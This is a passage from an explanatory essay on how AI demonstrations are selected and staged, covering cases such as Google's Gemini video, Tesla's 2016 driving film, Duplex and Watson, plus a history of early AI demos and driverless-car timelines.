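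An AI system's design may matter more than how people write about it. In another experiment with their mathematics questions, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants choose whether to give each question to a person or an AI. People solved 78 per cent of the easier questions and 23 per cent of the harder ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of both. The best policy was therefore to give the easier questions to people and the harder ones to the AI. On a final set of ten easier and ten harder questions, this would produce 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 from using only the AI and 10.1 from using only people.

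Some participants saw the AI as "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its replies. Others saw it as a "black box", with no name and no references to anything human. All of them made 60 practice choices and saw whether each one succeeded before making their final decision. Thirty-four per cent of those with Morgan chose AI for everything, compared with 15 per cent of those with the black box. Fifty-five per cent of those with Morgan chose the best policy, compared with 73 per cent of those with the black box.

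These figures come from a second sample of only 117 people. In the first sample, of 309, the black box also reduced the number of people who chose AI for everything, but it did not lead more people to the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux thought many participants had misjudged which questions were harder for people, so they labelled the two sets "grade school" and "high school" in the second sample. The black box also lowered participants' initial opinion of the AI, which explains only part of the difference.

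The findings of Hou's team and of Dreyfuss and Raux are compatible because the two studies changed different things and measured different outcomes. Hou's participants read about AI and gave opinions on broad social questions, whereas Dreyfuss and Raux's participants watched an AI succeed and fail and then decided when to rely on it. Participants with Morgan tended to assume that if it was good at one set of questions it would be good at the other, but those with the black box had stopped assuming this by the end of the practice round.

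ChatGPT looked much more like Morgan than like the black box. It had no human name, but it replied in conversation, wrote in the first person and displayed its answers as if someone were typing them. Its frequent disclaimer that it was a language model may have reduced the effect a little.

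## How demonstrations are selected and staged

In the experiments on how people judge AI, researchers picked the answers that participants saw, but in a product launch the company picks the answers and wants them to look good. It can also cut out the waiting, film in a setting that suits the system, or have a person help off camera. Most of this is ordinary marketing, and some of it is harmless. But each choice makes what viewers see a less reliable guide to how often the system works.

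### Experiments and displays

In July 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board drove a diesel train at 100 miles an hour into a steel flask of the kind it used to carry spent nuclear fuel. According to Discover magazine, about 1,500 guests watched, and the flask lost only 0.26 of its 100 pounds of internal pressure. Millions more saw the crash on television. In *Crash!*, Collins and Pinch (2002) quote the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, telling the cameras that if this didn't persuade people, "they're not going to be convinced by anything".

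Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, had used the crash in a 1988 paper to separate experiments from displays. Nobody knows the result of an experiment beforehand, and specialists often disagree about what it means. The organizers of a display know what should happen and rehearse until they can make it happen in front of an audience. Marshall presented the crash as a test of the flask, but Collins considered it a display because the engineers were confident that the flask would survive. Greenpeace objected that a real accident could be worse, for instance if a flask struck a bridge support. Viewers saw one flask survive one crash, but only an expert could tell them how that crash compared with others that might happen.

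Displays can also fail and become experiments again. In December 1984 two US agencies crashed a remote-controlled airliner in California to show that a fuel additive would prevent a fireball. The plane came down off target and burned for more than an hour, and specialists then argued over whether the crash had been a fair test.

One of the most famous AI demonstrations was a 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, played the board game Go live against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Eckel, Ernst and Schröter (2023), in *Tech*, call the match a demonstration "wrapped as a competition". It had some of the uncertainty of an experiment because DeepMind could not choose Lee's moves, and AlphaGo lost one of the five games.

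Most product demonstrations resemble theatre. Wally Smith described them this way in 2009 after interviewing people who present software to large organizations, and *Theatres of Failure* (Perriam, 2018) summarizes his argument. Smith borrowed an example from the sociologist Erving Goffman, in which a salesman vacuums a householder's floor. Both know he is there to act out how somebody could clean it. Smith called this a "theatre of use", in contrast to the "theatre of proof" in which a scientist such as Louis Pasteur tried to convince the public of a discovery.

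On this view, staging is a normal part of showing a product, and it misleads only when the audience mistakes a theatre of use for a theatre of proof. A householder watching a vacuum cleaner demonstration is unlikely to make that mistake, because they can check the carpet for dirt, but few people watching an AI system know which parts of the performance were difficult.

AI researchers had thought about this long before. Allen Newell, one of the founders of the field, wrote a memo for colleagues in 1975 called *On the Function, Design, Execution, and Care of Demos*. He distinguished three kinds of fake:

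- a recording or edited output that passes for a live run
- a live run in which nothing happens that a printout could not have shown
- a real system running in a partly simulated environment.

Newell accepted that there were legitimate reasons to fake, and noted that most films of computer performances were spliced together from several runs. His rule was that "all fakery must be announced clearly by the demo itself". Most of the companies in the cases below disclosed something, but often where few viewers would look, or years later.

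### Choosing the inputs and editing the time

Google introduced its Gemini model on 6 December 2023 with a video called "Hands-on with Gemini". A person draws, gestures and moves objects around a table while Gemini appears to watch and comment aloud. The video had a million views within a day, according to TechCrunch. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg later reported that Google's staff had filmed the hands, then given Gemini still frames from the footage and typed questions instead of video and speech.

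Google had published many of the real prompts on the same day, in a post by its creative director Alexander Chen (Chen 2023, *How it's Made*). They differ a good deal from what viewers saw. In the video, someone silently makes three hand gestures and Gemini immediately recognizes rock, paper, scissors. In Chen's post, Gemini interpreted the fist alone as a person knocking on a door and the scissors alone as the number two. It named the game only after receiving all three pictures at once with the message "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game."

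In another scene, Gemini tracks a ball under three shuffled cups. Chen's prompt numbered the cups' positions, defined a notation for the ball's position and worked through two swaps before asking about a third. So Gemini could do these tasks when the prompt included part of the method, which an ordinary user would not have known to include.

Google also edited the pace, noting in the video that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. This changed the impression the video gave, because much of the appeal was that Gemini responded like a person sitting at the table. Assembly's *Google Faces Backlash for Fabricating AI Interactivity* explained that the speed was itself suspicious, because processing images with a large model took so much computing at the time.

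Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video as "completely real", saying that all the prompts and responses were real, Fortune (2023) reported. Gemini did produce the answers, but the conversation shown never took place. By Newell's rule, Google had disclosed the minor fakery in the video and the major fakery only in a linked post. An American advertising watchdog later opened an inquiry, and Google agreed to unlist the video, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024). The watchdog did not rule on whether the video was misleading. By then Google had changed its practice. When it showed a similar assistant, Project Astra, in May 2024, it told the audience that it had filmed each part in a single take and in real time.

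### Keeping the best attempt

A maker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. If a system succeeds at a task with probability p, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a system succeeds 20 per cent of the time, the chance of getting at least one success to show from ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent. The table gives the chance for other cases.

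| Success rate | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Suppose a viewer thinks a system is equally likely to be good, succeeding 80 per cent of the time, or poor, succeeding 20 per cent of the time. If the viewer sees it succeed on a single unselected attempt, the chance that it is good rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If the maker chose the success from ten attempts, the chance rises only to 53 per cent, because a poor system would usually succeed at least once in ten attempts.

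The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but they often aren't. A system that lacks an ability will fail however many times its makers try. A genuine clip therefore proves that a system can do something, but it is almost no evidence of how reliably the system can do it.

Tesla's 2016 film of a car driving itself is the best-documented example. It opened with the statement that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted it on Twitter with the words "Tesla drives itself". *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* (Jin, 2023) reported how the film was made, based on 2022 testimony by Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, in a lawsuit over a 2018 crash that killed Walter Huang while he was using Autopilot. The car had followed a predetermined route that Tesla had mapped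 in 3D. Drivers had taken over during test runs, and one car had hit a fence in Tesla's car park while parking itself. The film showed the car stopping at red lights and pulling away at green ones, which the system on sale at the time did not do. Elluswamy said the aim had been "to portray what was possible to build into the system".

Tesla has not published the number of takes, but it told California's motor vehicle regulator that its cars drove 550 miles in autonomous mode in October and November 2016. Drivers took over 182 times, or about once every three miles. If takeovers came at random, about 4 per cent of ten-mile drives would finish without one, and 55 such drives, or 550 miles, would have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one clean run. This is only a rough illustration because real takeovers cluster at difficult junctions, but a car that needed help every few minutes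 could still produce a film without a takeover.

### Narrowing the setting

In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played an audience of developers two recordings of Duplex, a program that makes phone calls. It booked a haircut and handled a confusing call about a restaurant table, saying "um" and "mm-hmm" so naturally that the people who answered did not seem to notice anything odd.

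Google explained in a technical post that Duplex could not hold a general conversation, and that the key had been restricting it to a few narrow subjects that engineers could explore thoroughly. A phone call to a hair salon, for example, is likely to cover only a few details, such as the date, time, service and name. Duplex sounded as if it could talk about anything, so listeners who judged it as they would a person greatly overestimated its abilities.

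Reporters at Axios noticed that neither business in Google's Duplex recordings gave its name on answering, and that there was little background noise. They asked Google whether it had edited the calls and got no answer. Google later invited journalists to take calls from Duplex themselves, which showed that the program was real. In 2019, Google told The New York Times that people placed about a quarter of the calls and stepped in during about 15 per cent of the rest. On those figures, Duplex handled roughly 64 per cent of calls alone, even in the narrow setting Google had chosen for it.

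### Hidden human help

Google said from the start that Duplex could hand difficult calls to a human operator. Tesla was less open about human help at an event near Los Angeles on 10 October 2024, where its humanoid Optimus robots served drinks, chatted with guests and played games. Musk told the crowd that the robots would walk among them, but did not say that people were helping to control them remotely.

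One of the guests, the technology blogger Robert Scoble, posted that evening that humans were assisting the robots remotely. Bloomberg reported the same within days, and Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, told clients that the event had shown how well the robots could move more than how well their AI worked. A remotely controlled robot that can pour a drink still has capable hands and good balance, which are hard to build. But the robots impressed guests most by talking to strangers and deciding what to do next, and human operators did much of both.

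1X was more open about the same problem when it began taking orders for its $20,000 household robot, NEO, in October 2025. It told buyers that a remote operator could guide the robot through chores it had not yet learned. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal watched NEO fetch water and load a dishwasher, and reported that a person had controlled every task. Buyers could therefore judge the hardware and the AI separately.

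### Leaving out the failure rate

The most common omission in demonstrations is the failure rate, and leaving it out takes no trickery. Chen admitted that Gemini "won't always get this challenge right" in the cup game, but did not say how often it failed. Without that number, viewers cannot tell whether a feature is nearly finished or years away.

Apple promoted a new version of Siri, its voice assistant, before it was ready. In June 2024 Apple announced what it called a new era for Siri, which would use information from a user's messages and calendar and act across apps, according to Information Age's *Apple to pay iPhone users over delayed Siri AI*. Apple advertised these features with the iPhone 16 that September, then admitted in March 2025 that they would take longer than expected. Bloomberg reported that the technology was a "barely working prototype" when the promotion began, according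 to Nover's *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises*.

Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, disputed in June 2025 that the company had shown a mock-up. He said Apple had filmed real, working software, but that it was not yet good enough to release. Robby Walker, who had been running Siri, reportedly told staff that the new features worked properly between two thirds and 80 per cent of the time. That is reliable enough to film a demonstration, but even at 80 per cent, someone who made five requests a day would get through the day without a failure only about a third of the time.

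BBB National Programs reported that the advertising watchdog criticized the words "Available Now", which Apple had placed above a list of features. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) notes that some of the features arrived in stages over the next six months, and that the new Siri did not arrive in that time. In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a class action by iPhone buyers, according to Fortune (2026). Its demonstrations the following month were still recorded in advance, but *Apple’s WWDC AI demos looked more real after $250M false ad settlement* (2026) describes them as looking much more like working features.

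A live demonstration prevents a company from choosing its best attempt, but it still shows only one attempt, which may not be typical. In September 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the company's new smart glasses on stage, and the AI assistant repeatedly skipped ahead while a cook was asking it for a recipe. Zuckerberg blamed the Wi-Fi. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later explained that the cook's voice command had woken the assistant in every pair of the glasses in the building, and they had all sent requests to one development server. The rehearsals had gone well because fewer people were wearing the glasses. The failure therefore revealed very little about how the glasses would work in someone's kitchen.

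### Why Galactica failed and ChatGPT did not

In an open trial, users rather than the maker choose the inputs. Meta began such a trial on 15 November 2022, when it put a language model called Galactica online. Meta had trained it on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other reference texts, and said that it could summarize research, write encyclopaedia articles and solve mathematical problems. Users soon got it to write articles on the history of bears in space and the benefits of eating crushed glass. It also invented papers and attributed them to real scientists. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, tested it on subjects he knew and found that its answers were wrong or biased but sounded authoritative. Meta withdrew the public version after three days.

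ChatGPT appeared thirteen days later and also stated falsehoods confidently. OpenAI and Meta had both warned users about this, Meta in capital letters, so the warnings can't explain why only ChatGPT thrived.

What each company promised probably mattered most. Meta offered Galactica as a tool for science, where a made-up reference is a serious failure, while OpenAI offered ChatGPT as something to talk to. An invented article about bears in space would have been a success for ChatGPT if a user had asked for a funny story. Scientists also tested Galactica on their own fields, where they could spot errors at once, while many of ChatGPT's first users asked it for scripts, poems and code, which are easy to enjoy or to check.

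OpenAI had also tuned ChatGPT on human ratings, which Meta had not done with Galactica. Galactica wrote finished articles with section headings and references, a form that readers associate with editing and review, while ChatGPT replied in a chat window.

Meta also had more to lose. It was already a frequent target of complaints about misinformation, and it had little to gain from defending a research project. LeCun announced Galactica's withdrawal with irritation, writing that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it". OpenAI also faced harsh criticism in its first week, including Stack Overflow's ban, but left ChatGPT running. Nobody knows how Galactica would have fared if Meta had left it up for another month. The two cases differ in too many ways to single out one cause, but the comparison is evidence against the idea that the public simply rejects systems that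 make things up.

### How users filter what others see

Users choose which results of an open trial to post, so the results others see are still selected. ChatGPT had a button that generated a new answer to the same request, so any screenshot might be the best of several. The number of users has an even larger effect. If one conversation in 10,000 produces something astonishing, a million people with one conversation each will produce about a hundred astonishing results. The same arithmetic applies to absurd mistakes. People have little reason to post the ordinary answers, which are what a new user will mostly get.

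Widely shared examples can also be unflattering. In May 2024, the AI answers above Google's search results advised some users to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks, and these examples spread so widely that they seemed typical. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, acknowledged the odd answers but said that many of the circulating screenshots were fake. She wrote that answers breaking Google's content rules had appeared on fewer than one in seven million distinct searches. That figure covered only rule violations, so it did not show how often the answers were wrong.

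An open trial has a great advantage over a film because doubters can repeat the test. Anyone who saw a screenshot of ChatGPT could enter the same prompt and see what happened.

### The Bard advertisement

On 6 February 2023, Google advertised Bard, its response to ChatGPT, on Twitter with a question and an answer that the company had picked. The question was what discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope a parent could tell a nine-year-old about, and Bard answered, among other things, that the telescope had taken the very first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. Astronomers pointed out that a European telescope in Chile had done so in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that day as its shares fell by nearly 8 per cent.

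Google could choose what to show in its staged demonstration and still showed a wrong answer. Picking the best attempt removes only the errors that the person choosing can recognize, and a fluent false statement about telescopes looks just like a true one. Selection therefore filters out a car hitting a fence much more reliably than a chatbot getting a date wrong.

The size of the fall in Alphabet's shares was a poor measure of how serious the mistake was. Investors were also reacting to the prospect of real competition in search, since Microsoft had unveiled a chatbot for its Bing search engine the day before, and a Google event in Paris on the morning of the fall had offered little new. Alphabet's shares had recovered by early April. Microsoft's presentation also contained errors, including misstated figures from a quarterly report by the clothing company Gap. The engineer Dmitri Brereton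 found the errors by checking the answers against their sources and published them about a week after the launch, but Microsoft's shares had no comparable fall.

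## Earlier AI demonstrations and when the products came

Google's chatbot became an everyday product within a few years of its embarrassing advertisement. Some earlier demonstrations took half a century to lead to anything people could rely on, while one changed a whole science within a year. Here, a system counts as product-ready when it is reliable, cheap and safe enough for ordinary people to depend on it for a stated use. The use must be stated because a method may be ready for weather bulletins decades before it is ready for novels. Most of the cases below therefore have one date for a narrow use and a later one for the use that audiences imagined.

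### Machine translation, 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian fed Russian sentences into an IBM 701 computer, which printed English translations. IBM and Georgetown University ran the demonstration jointly, under Leon Dostert. The New York Times reported it on its front page, one of the few times machine translation has appeared there, according to *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954* (Hutchins, 1994).

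The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* reconstructs how they worked. Dictionary entries carried number codes, and one rule made the program look for a matching code on a nearby word. The Russian word "o", for example, can mean "about" or "of". When the program reached "o", it checked the previous word, and the code on "nauka" (science) selected "of". Another rule reversed two words, so that "gyeneral mayor" became "major general". The program did not identify which words were nouns or verbs, and it could choose between at most two translations of any word.

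IBM's press release mentioned more than 60 sentences. Paul Garvin, the linguist who worked out the rules, later listed 49, and the newspapers printed only 12. Most concerned chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "Gasoline is obtained out of crude oil". None contained a negative, a question or a second clause. Russian has no words for "the" and "a", and Garvin avoided nearly every sentence that needed one in English. Hutchins found that many codes were used for only one sentence. One elaborate set only made the computer print "site" instead of "place".

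Members of the Georgetown group said the demonstration was not a trick, because the program really ran and applied its rules. Hutchins accepts this for the chemistry sentences, where the team could have added new substances to the same patterns. He thinks the general sentences, which the newspapers preferred to quote, were little better than stored answers.

Dostert compared the event to the Wright brothers' first flights at Kitty Hawk, and told reporters that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. But he also forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" computers might well translate important fields in several languages. He guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The demonstration's ratio of rules to words would have required 480, so he was assuming that language becomes more regular as the dictionary grows, although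 in practice more words bring more double meanings.

The demonstration succeeded in raising money. The Central Intelligence Agency gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years through the National Science Foundation, and nearly $1.5 million later. The enlarged team studied the 1954 codes for a few months, then gave up on them. Researchers elsewhere complained that Dostert had publicized an incomplete system through newspapers, but several of them soon had projects of their own.

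In April 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to examine machine translation. The committee concluded in *Language and Machines* (1966) that the government had no shortage of human translators, and that machine output needed so much correction that it saved no money. It also compared recent machine translations with those from 1954 and found the older ones easier to read. The older ones read better because Garvin had picked the 1954 sentences to suit the program, while the later systems had to translate whatever Soviet scientists wrote.

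The main text of the ALPAC report is only 34 pages long. Hutchins (1996) judged that one appendix, in which the psychologist John Carroll measured the quality of human and machine translations, had as much influence as the rest. By the time Nelson (1967) covered the report for *Science*, only a few US institutions still had machine translation projects. Nelson reported that machine translation of general scientific text was not "in immediate prospect".

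The first dependable use was as narrow as the demonstration. From the late 1970s, a program called METEO translated weather bulletins from English into French for the Canadian government. This worked because forecasters use few words and repeat their phrases. Google Translate gave the public a free, tolerable general translator in 2006 and a much better one in 2016, when Google switched it to neural networks. Both versions learned from enormous collections of human translations. A general translator took decades mostly because no team could write enough rules by hand, and the computers and digital text needed for learning from translations did not exist in 1954.

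### The perceptron, 1958

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, was working on a way for machines to learn without hand-written rules. In July 1958 he and the US Navy, which paid for the work, showed reporters an IBM computer simulating his "perceptron". After about 50 attempts, it had learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

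A perceptron multiplies each input signal by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. When the output is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the weights. Rosenblatt proved that the procedure will find weights that sort all the examples correctly if any exist.

The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Days later, the Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. The machine that followed, the Mark I, captured images with a grid of 400 light sensors.

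In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1961) blamed the press, which he said had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". He insisted that a perceptron was a model of the brain and not an invention for recognizing patterns. But he had helped raise the expectations himself. In the summer of 1958, he wrote in a laboratory magazine that the world was about to see the birth of a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control" (Rosenblatt, 1958).

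The simplest perceptron has a limit that no amount of training can remove. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1, a task known as XOR. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ, the four cases require:

- both inputs 0, answer no: 0 ≤ θ
- only the first input 1, answer yes: w₁ > θ
- only the second input 1, answer yes: w₂ > θ
- both inputs 1, answer no: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

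Adding the two "yes" lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than θ, which contradicts the last line. Rosenblatt's machines had an extra layer of fixed units, which let them handle small cases like this. But Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) showed in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that such machines became impractically large for some simple judgements, such as whether all parts of a figure are connected.

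Rosenblatt died in 1971. About fifteen years later, researchers found a good way around the problem, according to *The Perceptron* (2026), a magazine article from the Indian Institute of Science. They put a trainable "hidden" layer between input and output and passed the error back through it. Rosenblatt had seen that something like this was needed, since his 1961 book has a section on "back-propagating error correction procedures". But he lacked a version that worked well and computers fast enough to run it on large problems.

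In the mid-1990s American banks began using neural networks from Bell Labs, where Yann LeCun led the work, to read handwritten amounts on cheques. Recognition of everyday objects in ordinary photographs reached consumer products around 2015. Rosenblatt's basic idea was right, unlike the Georgetown rules, but it took nearly four decades to become useful.

### ELIZA, 1966

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made no promises about his program ELIZA and worried about what other people saw in it. ELIZA held typed conversations, most famously in the manner of a psychotherapist who turns the patient's remarks into questions. It searched each message for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, split the sentence around it, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and put the pieces into a ready-made reply. A user who mentioned "my boyfriend" would get a remark about "your boyfriend".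 If ELIZA found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had said earlier.

ELIZA was an open trial, but the role of therapist hid its lack of knowledge, since a therapist can ask about a boat without knowing anything about boats. In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum hoped that a plain explanation of the program would dispel its magic. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he described how his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges so she could talk to it privately. He wrote that he had not realized that very short contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

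Some specialists were just as willing to trust it. The Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues suggested in 1966 that a computer of this kind could treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum found this more disturbing than his secretary's reaction, because psychiatrists should have known what the program left out. Colby later wrote Parry, a chatbot that imitated a patient with paranoia. In October 1972 the network engineer Vint Cerf connected Parry to ELIZA over the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, as *Intelligence is not Artificial* recounts.

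Weizenbaum's story is an anecdote about one person, and wanting privacy does not prove that someone believes a program understands them, since people also want privacy for their diaries. But the story counts against Allen Newell's view that a demonstration is honest as long as it discloses its tricks, because the secretary knew what she was talking to. A program that could converse on almost any subject reached the public with ChatGPT, 56 years after ELIZA. ChatGPT did not use ELIZA's method, and adding more keywords to ELIZA would never have produced it.

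### SHRDLU, around 1970

SHRDLU appeared to understand what people typed much more deeply than ELIZA did. Terry Winograd wrote it at MIT for his doctorate between 1968 and 1970. It controlled a robot arm in a simulated scene, where a table held coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. A user could tell it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it in the box, and SHRDLU would work out which block "it" referred to, clear anything out of the way and carry out the order. If a user asked why it had moved a block, it could trace the reason back to an earlier instruction.

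SHRDLU turned each sentence into a small program that searched or changed a simulated table of blocks. This worked because it had a complete and correct record of every object, and its world contained nothing beyond the table and the objects on it. It never had to recognize a block by sight, deal with dropping one, or interpret a word for something outside that world, such as "Tuesday".

Winograd made few predictions, but others in his laboratory made many. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky later disputed the quotation.

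In a 1991 interview for the Charles Babbage Institute, Winograd recalled that he had worked through SHRDLU's famous conversation line by line. The program would probably have handled a question close to one in the script, but he had not tried to let anyone else use it. The pressure at the time, he said, was for "something you could demo". By the time of the interview, he had become a critic of the whole approach.

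Winograd's method failed to spread because he had written the meaning of each word as a procedure about blocks. A program about hospitals or kitchens would have needed new procedures for nearly every word, along with the everyday knowledge that people never state. Siri, released in 2011, handled simple spoken commands dependably enough to set a timer. ChatGPT brought the public software that follows complicated instructions in ordinary English. Robots that do the same with real objects took longer still, as 1X's reliance on remote operators for its household robot shows.

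### Watson, 2011

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat the two most successful contestants in the history of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, finishing with $77,147 against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. This was harder to stage than Winograd's conversation because the opponents were trying to win and IBM did not write the clues, which were full of puns and covered almost any subject.

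The show still suited Watson in several ways. It received each clue as text, the producers left out clues that relied on sound or pictures, and it could press the buzzer with a speed and consistency that people found hard to match. Watson generated many possible answers to each clue and scored each one using evidence from about 200 million stored pages. Contestants can usually stay silent, so it buzzed only when its confidence was high enough. In the one kind of round where everyone must answer, Watson answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities". It had bet only $947, so it lost little.

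IBM soon presented Watson as an adviser to doctors. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced in 2013 that it would use Watson in its mission to eradicate cancer, and Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York helped IBM train a version to recommend treatments. IBM spent about $4 billion buying companies that held health data.

Auditors from the University of Texas found that MD Anderson had spent $62 million on its project before shelving it, without using the system to treat patients. In 2018 the health news site STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations, and reported that doctors had trained the system largely on invented patients. IBM sold most of the business to an investment firm in 2022.

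The skill that won Watson the quiz was only a small part of what the hospitals needed. A quiz clue has one right answer, which someone has already written down, but oncologists often disagree about the best treatment, the evidence for a given patient may be thin, and the facts about that patient are in hurried notes full of abbreviations. MD Anderson also had an ordinary software problem, because it changed its records system and nobody adapted Watson to the new one.

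Doctors did eventually get a widely used tool for part of the job. The company OpenEvidence said in 2025 that more than 40 per cent of US physicians used its chatbot daily to get answers to medical questions, with references to published research. The figure is the company's own and measures use, not accuracy. The chatbot also covers only the task of finding research, the part of medicine most like answering *Jeopardy!* questions.

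### Driverless cars, 2005

In March 2004 the US military's research agency, DARPA, held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. No vehicle got further than about seven and a half miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Sebastian Thrun's team from Stanford University won with a car called Stanley. The teams received the route as a list of coordinates shortly before the start, and the desert had no pedestrians, junctions or oncoming traffic. In 2007 DARPA held a contest in a mock town on a closed air base, where the vehicles had to deal with other cars and follow traffic rules. Google hired Thrun and several of his rivals, and in 2009 it started the driverless car project that became Waymo.

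Google's cofounder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to ride in driverless cars within five years. In 2016 Ford announced that it would build a car without a steering wheel for taxi services by 2021. It closed its self-driving venture in 2022. Tesla released the 2016 video of a car driving itself, and in April 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

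In October 2020, about three years later than Brin had predicted, Waymo opened rides with no one in the driver's seat to the public in part of the Phoenix area. It now operates in 15 US cities and provided 15 million rides in 2025 (Hong, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026). On 14 October 2026 it opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, *From the road*). Later that month Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Waymo's cars had driven more than 300 million autonomous miles (观点新媒体, *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里*, 2026).

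*What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that, over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, Waymo counted 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or worse, than it would expect from comparable human drivers. It also reports that on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Several had driven into a closed construction zone, and one had tried to get round police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May for similar reasons, and had brought them back in late July after making changes. In November it paused them in every market.

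The company's figures and the regulator's ban are compatible. The comparison comes from Waymo, but even if it is exactly right, it averages over all miles driven, few of which are in freeway construction zones. A system can be much safer than people overall and still fail repeatedly in one situation that any competent driver would recognize.

California's public data show how much support the service needs. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed the third quarter of 2026:

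| Waymo in California, July–September 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Rides | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | 33.3 million |
| Share of miles with no passenger | 47.9% |
| Stops at which remote staff helped a car | 161,824, or about one every 206 miles |
| Collisions, including the slightest contact | 201, or 6.0 per million miles |

The collision rate was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the state has published such figures. Remote help per mile did not fall, so each extra mile still adds work for staff. Empty miles rose much faster than rides, perhaps because Waymo added cars before it had the customers for them.

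The service doesn't pay for itself either. Hong reported that Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo and some smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Robotaxis are reliable enough for ordinary people to use in certain cities, but it is not yet clear that they are cheap enough to last without investors. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Nusca that companies should promise less than they can deliver, and that they would earn more trust by being open about the limits and the remote staff.

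Tesla instead tried to turn a driver-assistance feature, which a person must supervise, into a system that drives unsupervised. Its robotaxis in Austin appeared to be running without supervision by August 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). *Tesla confirms Cybercab launch coming next week* (Lambert, 2026) put the robotaxi fleet at about two dozen cars that month. In early September, Tesla said its robotaxis had driven a total of one million unsupervised miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Waymo had driven more than 270 times as far by June.

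Waymo called the attempt to develop driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit", without naming Tesla (Lambert, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). This is close to Hubert Dreyfus's first-step fallacy, though Waymo is a competitor with an interest in making the claim. On 3 December 2026 Musk told shareholders he was 99 per cent confident that Tesla's unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year". Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, notes that the company's two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, runs only inside mapped areas, and that each country sets its own rules for driverless cars. Musk's missed forecast of a million robotaxis in 2020 is a good reason to discount the new one, although Tesla now has some driverless cars on the road and had none then.

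Self-driving cars took so long mainly because they keep encountering rare situations on the road and a mistake can kill. Serious crashes are also so infrequent that a company must drive a very long distance to show that its cars have fewer of them. Regulators added some delay, but in California they acted in response to specific failures.

### AlphaFold and GPT-3, 2020

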